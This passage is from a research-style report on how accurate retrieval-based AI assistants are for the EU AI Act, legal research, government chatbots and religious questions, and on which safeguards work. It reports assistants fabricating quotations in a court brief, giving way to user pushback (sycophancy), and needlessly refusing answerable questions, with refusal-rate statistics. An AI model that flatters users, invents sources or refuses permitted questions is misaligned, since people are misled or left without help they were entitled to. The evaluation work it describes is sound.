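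A builder can also cause the wrong answer by loading a faulty copy of the law. INNOQ's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, a page in an online browser for the Act, gives a version of Article 27 that covers "points 2 to 8 of Annex III". This wording includes gas supply, which the official text excludes. An assistant built on that copy would give the contractor the wrong advice even though it followed the copy exactly.

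Averaged over all assistants and both modes, answers failed at least one criterion on 30.8 per cent of the questions the annotator had rated as hard, compared with 16.6 per cent of easy ones and 15.8 per cent of medium ones. But they failed about the same share of individual criteria on hard questions (12.6 per cent) as on easy ones (13.0 per cent). Hard questions had more criteria, 3.7 on average compared with 1.8 for easy ones, and difficulty no longer made a significant difference once Virgolin and colleagues had allowed for the number of criteria. There were only 18 hard questions, so this isn't certain, but the assistants seem to have had more trouble covering every point than dealing with difficult law.

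Assistants sometimes omitted small qualifications that change who has a duty. When asked what a deployer must do if it suspects that a high-risk system presents a risk, they often left out that only certain kinds of risk count, such as risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (30 of 48 verdicts). When asked to list the Act's risk categories, many included "limited risk" without mentioning that this isn't a legal term (33 of 48). The phrase is common in commentary on the Act, so the models may well have learned it in training.

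### Two answers that may be better than the rubric

In another question, a company uses a high-risk system and wants to use it for something outside its intended purpose. The company's lawyers are sure that the new use is on neither of the Act's lists of high-risk uses. The assistant has to say whether the company may go ahead and whether it must keep logs. The expected answer is that the company needn't keep logs if the use isn't high-risk, and 39 of 48 verdicts on this point were failures. Pharos Labs's assistant replied that logs "must still be retained for at least six months".

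The assistant seems to have misapplied a real rule. The six-month rule applies to deployers of high-risk systems, but the question describes the use as harmless.

The assistant may still be right. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe as the purpose defined by the provider. A company that finds a new use for the system doesn't change the provider's intended purpose, so it arguably still deploys a high-risk system and must keep the logs. Under the rubric itself, a good answer should cite Article 26(1), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. If that duty applies to the new use, the duty to keep logs in the same article presumably does too. The best answer would probably have explained both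 readings.

The question about corrective action is a clearer case. A provider learns that its high-risk system presents a risk and asks whether it must immediately correct the system, investigate the causes, or both. The rubric requires "both", and 28 of 48 verdicts were failures. After the simulated user objected, Pharos Labs's assistant answered that corrective action "is separately triggered only where the system is considered non-compliant".

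The European Commission's *Article 20* page supports the assistant. The first paragraph requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think doesn't conform to the Act. The second requires a provider that becomes aware of a risk to investigate the causes and inform the authorities. In practice a risk will often be a reason to suspect non-compliance, and then the provider has to do both. But a system can comply with the Act and still present a risk, and Article 82 has a separate procedure for that case.

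A summary above the legal text on the same page blurs this distinction because it ties corrective action to non-compliance and then mentions the investigation without stating its separate trigger. An assistant that retrieved the summary instead of the article could easily have answered "both", and would probably have passed.

### When is "not necessarily" a wrong answer?

Assistants most often failed two questions about whether a particular kind of system is high-risk when it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. One is about systems that structure information or remove duplicates (45 failures in 48 verdicts), and the other is about systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them (43 in 48). The criterion for both questions requires a clear "no" and counts "not necessarily" as a fail.

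According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications as examples of such tasks. So the usual answer to the question about duplicates is no.

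But under Article 6, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that structures job applications by turning each one into a profile of the candidate's reliability could easily do that. The exception for detecting patterns also requires that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The question includes nothing about human review, so an unqualified "no" would leave out that condition.

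The Commission's draft guidelines also support this. They require the provider to show that an exception applies, and they remove the exception when the tool is part of a larger system that influences decisions about individuals. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the test's cut-off date, but the sentence on profiling was in the Act from the start. Virgolin and colleagues even included that sentence in the conversation they put before each question in the second mode.

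They acknowledge that the two criteria may partly reflect the annotator's preference for decisive answers. The rubric seems mostly at fault. Still, "Not necessarily" is a poor answer if the assistant stops there, because the user can't tell what the answer depends on. "No, provided it only tidies the data and doesn't profile anyone" would be faithful and useful.

Hedging is a fault when the user has already given the decisive facts. One user asks about logs for a powerful language model that checks whether emails contain payment confirmations. GPT-5.5, given five excerpts, replied that this "would not normally be high-risk unless it falls within a high-risk category", and the judge failed the answer. That verdict was reasonable here, because the use clearly isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the model's size, which matters under other parts of the Act, is irrelevant to the question.

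On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in the compliance checkers' reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Tao and colleagues accept that some hedging is appropriate, but they recommend that a report state its current conclusion, identify the missing fact, and explain how that fact would change the result. The faithful answer about the handbook nearly does this for clause 3, though the missing piece there is clear wording rather than a fact.

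These disputes also affect how to read the scores. In the first mode, Pharos Labs's assistant failed 12 of the 110 questions, including the two "not necessarily" questions and the one about logs. Up to a quarter of its measured errors may therefore be defensible readings of the Act. In a check by Virgolin and colleagues, a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 verdicts examined, but this shows only that the judge applied the criteria as written. One person wrote those criteria and one other reviewed them.

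### A specialised assistant and a lawyer's second look

*TESSA*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to build the steps into the assistant. Its developers gave a custom version of ChatGPT the guide to the Act that they had published for small firms, a list of AI uses with their risk levels, and instructions to identify the user's purpose, role and risk level before giving advice. They compared it with plain ChatGPT, on the same model, using 100 questions. A language model helped grade the answers first, and a lawyer specialising in AI regulation then reviewed them.

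| Measure (answers out of 100) | TESSA | Plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matches the expected answer, first grading | 90 | 83 |
| Fully matches the expected answer, after the lawyer's review | 71 | 70 |
| Lawyer: strong legal alignment | 53 | 67 |
| Lawyer: low risk of hallucination | 61 | 78 |
| Lawyer: strong educational clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Lawyer: suitable as governance guidance (strong) | 84 | 76 |
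| Lawyer: strong overall | 59 | 75 |

The lawyer's review reduced a seven-point lead to a single answer. Most of the downgraded answers were generally right but left out a nuance or a duty specific to the user's role, and a lenient grader tends to miss such omissions. TESSA gave two plainly wrong answers and ChatGPT gave none.

The lawyer also preferred plain ChatGPT on legal alignment and overall quality, even though the expected answers came partly from the guide that TESSA was built on. TESSA was clearer and more practical. According to the paper, the answers rated as riskier for hallucination mostly contained unsupported assumptions or overgeneralised statements rather than invented duties. This may be because an assistant told to identify a role and a risk level will assign them even when the question doesn't provide enough facts, though the paper doesn't test this. A single lawyer's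 ratings could reflect personal taste, but the results give no reason to think that loading a guide and a procedure into a general model makes its legal answers more correct.

### When the user objects

People often push back when they dislike an answer, and models tend to agree with them even when the person is wrong. This is called *sycophancy*. The employee might reply that a colleague on a fixed-term contract carried over five days last year. This doesn't change clause 2, but a sycophantic assistant would apologise and tell her that she can carry over five days too.

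In the second mode of the AI Act test, the simulated user wrote that the answer didn't seem correct and might contain hallucinations, then repeated the question. The two best purpose-built assistants each lost about three points, and GPT-5.5 with web search lost more than four. The score of GPT-5.5 with five excerpts hardly changed. Two of the weaker assistants improved, by 4.6 and 5.8 points. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the objection prompted the assistants to try again, which helps when the first answer was poor.

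These results are only partly reassuring, because the user didn't propose a different answer for the assistant to agree with, and the message invited it to reconsider before answering. An employee who wants her eight days will push for that answer. The published scores also show only the net change, so an assistant could have abandoned several correct answers and corrected as many wrong ones without its score changing. The performance of Ansari, the assistant restricted to Islamic sources, fell much further when users insisted or appealed to sympathy.

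Tao and colleagues recorded a conversation in which a checker first classed a system as prohibited, then changed this to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a tool that changes its answer so easily could also abandon a correct classification. Tao and colleagues warn that a firm could keep arguing until it gets the result it wants. The firm would then have a professional-looking report that an auditor might find hard to fault.

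### When the text has changed

The AI Act test leaves out an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Virgolin and colleagues kept testing assistants until about mid-August, so an assistant that searched the web near the end could have found the new law and lost marks for reporting it.

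The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) explain several of the changes. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados gives the date of the new prohibitions, and *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates for corrective action.

| Question | Act as of 1 May 2026 | Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI practices are banned? | The original list in Article 5 | Also systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
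| From when must providers investigate risks and correct faulty systems? | 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| Who may process sensitive personal data to correct bias? | Providers of high-risk systems | Also their deployers, and providers and deployers of other systems and models |
| What must a firm do about its staff's knowledge of AI? | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support its development |

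If a provider today asks an assistant with the old text about corrective action, the assistant may explain Article 20 correctly but fail to mention that it doesn't apply yet. The gas contractor could also get an outdated answer, because the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and excludes those that only improve performance or efficiency. A system that only makes the gas network cheaper to run is now less likely to be high-risk.

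Replacing the old text with the new one solves only part of the problem, because the right version depends on when the events took place. If the firm cuts the carry-over to three days from January, an employee who asks in February about last year's leave may still be entitled to five. An assistant with only the new handbook will tell her three. If both editions are indexed, a search may return either version of clause 1, because the two are almost identical. To avoid this, the builder has to label each version with its dates, and the assistant needs to have the year she is asking about.

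TESSA's makers designed a process for keeping their assistant up to date:

1. An automated program collects possible updates from EU sources and academic databases.
2. It removes duplicates and puts the rest in a queue.
3. Human reviewers check each item for relevance, accuracy and consistency with the assistant's purpose.
4. Only the items they approve go into the assistant's sources.

The human check keeps a program from adding a draft or a mistaken commentary as if it were law, but the assistant stays out of date until someone has worked through the queue. Even once the amendment is added, a reviewer has to find and correct any passages in the guide TESSA relies on that still contain the old dates. The paper describes this process but doesn't test it. Its evaluation ran from April to June 2026, before the Omnibus took effect. The paper also doesn't report how long an update takes or whether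 the reviewers have missed any.

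## What do the records from law, medicine and public services show?

Lawyers, business owners and airline passengers already act on answers from chatbots and AI research tools, and some of the results are on record. The legal records include a controlled test of commercial tools and a growing number of court decisions. Those from public services include an audit of a city's chatbot and a government's evaluation of its own chatbot. Most of these assistants search huge collections, so finding the right passage is harder for them than for an assistant with one handbook. But their users, like an employee using a handbook assistant, still have to judge answers that look authoritative.

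### Three legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant suppliers of legal research in the United States, began selling AI assistants in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) checked these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that produced the worst answers.

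Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand:

- An answer was *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.
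- It was *incomplete* if the tool declined, gave an irrelevant reply, or answered correctly without citing anything.
- It was *accurate* if it was correct and its citations supported it.

This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases. It includes an answer that links to a real judgment but misreports it, an error that LexisNexis's promise about links didn't cover. But the grading was lenient about omissions. An answer that correctly addressed only part of the question counted as correct, so the shallow answer about unused leave might well have passed if it had included a citation.

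| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. But a tool can also lower its rate by giving fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about 21 per cent of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, 44 per cent of Westlaw's, and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

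The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often a lawyer would get a bad answer in ordinary work. The grading also involved some judgment. A second grader independently marked 48 of the answers and gave the same label to 85 per cent of them.

The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved to find out what caused the error. An error could have several causes.

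| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found useful material and then misread it. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, for example, the game's maker had announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property, but the tool attributed this to the court. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed both errors.

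Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. If so, this apparent safeguard made checking harder, because the claims most likely to be wrong had no source attached.

Some of these problems are specific to case law, because a handbook has no rival courts and no losing party whose arguments a model could mistake for the ruling. But an outdated edition of a handbook or statute poses a problem similar to that of an overruled case.

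### A dispute over the product, and what came of it

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches practical guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not cases and statutes. The legal technology site LawNext reported that critics called the comparison unfair. The "nearly zero" claim had been about Westlaw's tool, which the researchers hadn't tested. One law firm's research chief gave that tool a question from the study that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, and the tool corrected the mistake.

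The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company maintained that the Westlaw tool was "the right tool for this work" and now granted access. In the new test, Westlaw's tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, which supported the critics' objection, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 175 for the other tool, so it had more chances to make an error.

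LexisNexis objected that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. Thomson Reuters launched a successor, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2025 and advertised it as agentic. The rates of 17 to 33 per cent therefore describe products from the spring of 2024. Sources such as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quote them as the current rates for legal research systems with retrieval. Today's tools probably hallucinate less, but the 2024 figures can't show how much less.

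### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

The newer tools still make serious mistakes, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows. John Farris appealed an increase in his sentencing range for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload lower-court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and later prepared a reply brief the same way. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

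The brief cited three real sources for quotations that don't appear in them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It falsely quoted the court in another case, *United States v. Anthony*, as finding no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he did. Howe accepted that the false quotations came from the software and that he hadn't checked the draft properly.

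One of the quotations was supposedly from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, a single public text. Anyone who had searched it for the quoted words would have found they weren't there.

The opinion doesn't explain how CoCounsel produced the errors. It may have retrieved the cases and misread them, or filled gaps from its training. Drafting an argument for one side also differs from answering a neutral question, because asking a model to help a client can lead it to describe precedents as more favourable than they are.

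*Farris* is one of many such cases, most of which involve other tools. By June 2026, a database by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases about the improper use of generative AI in court filings, according to the law library at the University of North Carolina. About 60 per cent involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers.

The same article describes how an invented case got into the research databases. In 2023, a judge disciplining lawyers for citing made-up cases attached one of them to his opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fake case's full text, with working links, and took a few days to remove it. An assistant searching either database then could have retrieved the case from a trusted source and cited it faithfully.

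### What the medical evidence can't settle

A clinical guideline is structured like the handbook. It recommends a treatment in one place and elsewhere, perhaps in another chapter, excludes patients who are pregnant or have kidney disease. An assistant that finds the recommendation but misses the exclusion would make the same mistake as one that tells the employee she may carry over five days, but the consequences would be worse.

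The medical studies described earlier tested related tasks, summaries of research in Peters and Chin-Yee and short medical sub-questions in Elchafei and colleagues. Retrieval can make an answer worse if the builder forbids the model from using outside knowledge and the search returns the wrong pages. This probably happened often in the Elchafei experiment. It is better for the model to decline in that situation, but a doctor who needs an answer may not see a refusal as an improvement.

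Neither study shows how often a clinician who consults a guideline assistant would get wrong advice. To measure that, clinicians would have to grade one model's answers to the same questions with and without the guideline, and some questions would have to involve patients to whom an exclusion applies. Without such results, medicine can't be compared with law and public services.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

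New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. In 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found it gave advice that was illegal to follow. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

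The city kept the chatbot online. It added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, corrected some of them, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, promised to fix the problems.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that nearly two years later, refusals were a large part of the problem with the chatbot. The office that ran it had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer, and 23 had gone unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about disposing of business waste, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. Changing "kid 5 year old" to "5 year old kid", or "nyc" to "NYC", could also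 change the result, which puts people who aren't fluent in English at a disadvantage.

The office replied that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the wrong total. Dividing by the number of questions people had asked would have put accuracy between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent in the weekly reports for August 2025. The office's figure also left out answers that it had marked as having room for improvement.

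The two sides also disagreed about user satisfaction. The auditors reported that 71 per cent of feedback was negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25 per cent of responses. Both were probably counting the same complaints. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. Fifty is 71 per cent of 70 and 2.3 per cent of 2,200. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating, and people who received a confident wrong answer may have been happy with it.

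In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it was a possible way to save money. It cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Neither the audit nor The Markup's report traces the wrong answers to the search, the model or the source pages, so other builders can use them to decide what to test, but not to work out which part needs fixing.

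### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published much more about its assistant. An October 2025 transparency record from DSIT, the government's technology department, describes an index of about 100,000 pages of guidance split into roughly 700,000 chunks. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the system searches by meaning and then favours more current and relevant types of document. The model receives each chunk with a description of its page and the headings above it, which should reduce the loss of context that plain chunking causes. Another language model checks each answer before the user sees it.

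Two public pilots came before the launch. In the first, about 10,000 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app. Experts and automated tools assessed samples of the answers. During development, accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent, and the assistant now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

If the 90 per cent accuracy figure covers only the questions the chatbot answered, about 79 per cent of people with a suitable question got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). According to ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, a page from an accountants' professional body, people asked more than 15,000 questions after a quiet release in March 2026. At the same rates, and if all the questions were within scope, around 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate, though many of these would have been incomplete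 rather than false.

The evaluation compares answers with GOV.UK's own guidance, so it measures whether they are faithful and complete but would not detect an error in the guidance. The service also published a single accuracy figure for all topics, so a user can't tell whether answers about tax are as reliable as those about driving licences.

LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official figure, though with a much smaller sample. In one case, the assistant opened with what looked like a definite answer and only later suggested checking whether the user's income was above a threshold. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relays a report in *The Times* in which the tax expert Dan Neidle criticised answers about capital gains tax and tax-free childcare. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported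 answer that left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to apply it. The developers had given the assistant the ability to ask clarifying questions, but it has to recognise that a fact is missing before it can ask for it.

These examples come from critics who were looking for mistakes, so they can't show how common such answers are. But they fit the service's own account that inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question. Tax was also among the subjects people asked about most, and tax rules have many thresholds and exceptions.

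The government's descriptions of the tool may add to the confusion. In the transparency record, it describes the tool as giving "personalised answers", but at launch it emphasised that the tool isn't designed to give personalised advice. Someone asking whether she qualifies for childcare support probably won't notice the difference.

### Rates from tests, consequences from incidents

A test with fixed questions gives an error rate for each tool and allows a fair comparison between them. Magesh and colleagues gave Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI the same questions and found that Westlaw's hallucinated about twice as often. The 1,058 court cases don't allow such a comparison because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each tool. A rise in the number of cases could also reflect more use, worse software or more watchful judges.

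Incidents also enter the record only when someone notices them. Howe's case was noticed because of a file name, and a lawyer who had renamed the file might have been more likely to escape notice. The MyCity audit doesn't show whether any business owner followed the chatbot's advice about tips.

Tests cover only the uses that researchers thought of. Magesh and colleagues asked questions in a chat window and explicitly excluded the drafting of longer legal documents, the task in which CoCounsel produced the errors in *Farris*. No test of the software alone could have shown that a lawyer with 40 years' experience would work on a draft for six hours without looking up its quotations. The New York audit found that the chatbot gave different answers to the same question, a fault that researchers would miss if they asked each question only once.

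The GOV.UK pilots fall between the two, since real users asked their own questions and assessors graded a sample. This is probably the best way for anyone introducing an assistant to evaluate it, although in this case the organisation that built the tool also ran the evaluation. The published results don't compare the assistant's error rate with that of a human adviser on a government helpline, and Magesh and colleagues didn't compare the tools they tested with a human researcher, so a 10 per cent error rate could be better or worse than what people had before.

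### Who has answered for wrong advice?

In the cases with a legal outcome, responsibility fell on whoever had passed the advice on.

| Case | What went wrong | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | A chatbot misstated the refund rules | The airline paid the passenger |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | A lawyer filed an unchecked AI-drafted brief | The lawyer paid $2,500 |
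| *United States v. Farris* (2026) | A lawyer filed briefs with false quotations | The lawyer lost his fee and the case, and his client had to wait |
| MyCity (2023–2026) | A chatbot gave unlawful advice to businesses | The city closed the chatbot |

The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt* is the most relevant to an organisation that offers an assistant to the public. The chatbot said the passenger could apply for the reduced bereavement fare even after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. The airline argued that the passenger could have found the correct rule there, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

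A link to the right page didn't protect the airline when the answer above it was wrong. Many builders rely on links to make up for errors, but the research on citations shows that most readers never open them.

Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The passenger had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost $979.48, and received the difference, plus interest and fees.

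Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is evidence about responsibility, not about language models. It is also a small-claims decision. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a clear warning would have changed the result, because the airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. That question matters because such warnings are now common. GOV.UK Chat, for example, reminds users to check its answers.

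Courts have been stricter with professionals, who have a duty to check what they submit. The Sixth Circuit held that this duty applies even to tools from trusted suppliers, and it cited the study by Magesh and colleagues in support. It also held that citing real cases didn't excuse Howe. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It ordered the appointment of a new lawyer to write new briefs, which further delayed Farris's appeal. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer who hadn't verified an AI-drafted brief and then wasn't forthcoming about it.

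None of these decisions made the software's supplier pay. Magesh and colleagues suggest that suppliers could face claims for misleading advertising or for negligently selling a product with known defects, but they describe the negligence claim as largely untested. For now, a firm that buys an assistant should expect to be held responsible for the assistant's mistakes. If the employee's company told her through its assistant that she could carry over five days, and she booked them, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would make it hard for the company to blame the assistant. Employment law might lead to a different result, and *Moffatt* doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

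Responsibility is least clear when a government's assistant makes a mistake. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the New York official in charge of small business services alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion that year. "That can't happen to government," he said, because the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. The reports on MyCity mention no compensation for anyone who followed its advice. The appeals section of GOV.UK Chat's transparency record states only that the tool makes no decisions, but a taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax.

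## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

An organisation can try to prevent its assistant's mistakes by having it decline when the passages don't contain the answer, checking each answer before the user sees it, copying quotations straight from the source, training the model to keep to its text, or limiting the questions it takes. Each safeguard has a drawback, such as refused questions, longer waits or more work for staff. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on short general-knowledge questions and hardly ever on a single rule book.

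### Declining when the passages fall short

An assistant can test whether the retrieved passages are good enough before it answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if they contain everything needed for a plausible, definite answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a language model can run the test with only the question and the passages. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

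Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched people's verdicts in 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. The researchers also had several models answer those questions. The table shows how three of them responded to the 52 questions whose passages were insufficient.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
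| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Giving models passages to read may make them less cautious. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without passages and 52 per cent with them, while Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent. But part of that drop is intended, since the passages let the models answer questions they couldn't before.

A builder could make the assistant refuse every question that fails the test. Joren and colleagues advise against this for general use, because on larger sets of questions the models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly anyway, from memory, by inference or by a lucky guess. They combined the test's result with the model's own confidence and had the model decline only when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the model gave, by 2 to 10 per cent. For a handbook assistant,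 refusing every question that fails the test makes more sense, because an answer that the passages don't support isn't the employer's rule even if it is true.

The test can fail to detect that the search missed a relevant clause, which matters more for rules than for trivia. If the search finds clause 1 but misses clause 2, the passages still contain a plausible, definite answer to "How many days can I carry over?", so the assistant would pass the test and give the misapplied answer.

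### How many good questions does it refuse?

Newer tests also count needless refusals. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They asked the same questions again with the relevant passages removed. They also added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages. They instructed the models to say when they couldn't answer. The table averages the Japanese and English versions.

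| Model | Rightly declined | Needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions, and the handbook can't answer 100 of them. At these rates, GPT-5 would answer about 8 of those 100 anyway and refuse 58 of the other 900. Claude Sonnet 4 would answer 4 of the 100 and refuse 233 of the 900. That is four fewer unsupported answers than GPT-5, but 175 more refusals of questions the handbook can answer.

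The real rates could be quite different, because the test is small and newer models have replaced all five. Claude declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English but only 8 in Japanese. Only three of the test's questions have a passage cut off in the middle, the case most like losing clause 2 at a chunk boundary.

Models do worse on harder tests. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and used language models to rewrite the questions or their passages so that they contained a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. The best model declined to answer for the right reason 73 per cent of the time with one document. The best rate with several documents was 47 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a model that rightly declined but gave the wrong reason was counted as failing.

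In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4 per cent of the flawed questions it should have refused. But it also refused over 60 per cent of the answerable questions, which the researchers had deliberately made slightly unclear. False premises may be easier for some assistants to handle, since Ansari challenged nearly all of them in an earlier test.

Using a bigger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Muhamed and colleagues found that neither size nor longer reasoning improved refusals, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise reports that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better with unanswerable questions. *MARO* (2026), which tests assistants on Korean policy reports, also cites earlier work on responses that decline a question and then answer it anyway. A builder who counts every response that says "I can't find this in the handbook" as safe would miss those.

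### "I don't know" in religious questions

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (*Sacred or Synthetic?*, 2025) tested whether a warning in the prompt is enough to make a model decline when it is unsure. They wrote 120 questions on Islamic law from a standard encyclopaedia, with an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and English. The models had no text to search. Without the warning, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 46 per cent of the questions in English and 28 per cent in Arabic, and no other model did better in either language.

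A tenth of the questions came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" at the slightest doubt or go to jail. With this instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 per cent of the Arabic questions, answered about 9 per cent correctly and got 1 per cent wrong. On the English questions, it declined about 20 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45 per cent wrong.

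A stricter prompt with more warnings had the opposite of its intended effect on Fanar, a small Arabic and English model. In English, Fanar declined 25 per cent of questions under the milder prompt and 4 per cent under the stricter one. Each model was asked only 48 questions per language, but the changes are too large to be mostly chance. Builders who rely on warnings therefore have to test them again for every model and language.

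Gemini had a very low error rate in Arabic, but it would have left nine in ten believers without an answer. An assistant that could search the encyclopaedia would have less reason to decline, though the study didn't test one. Atif and colleagues also argue that an assistant should do more than decline when someone asks about money or family matters, because a competent adviser would notice which facts are missing and ask for them.

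### Checking the answer after writing it

An assistant can also write its answer first and then check whether the passages support it. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, compared this with checking beforehand whether the passages contain an answer. They used two measures:

Precision = supported answers that the check passed / all answers that the check passed

Recall = supported answers that the check passed / all questions that the passages could answer

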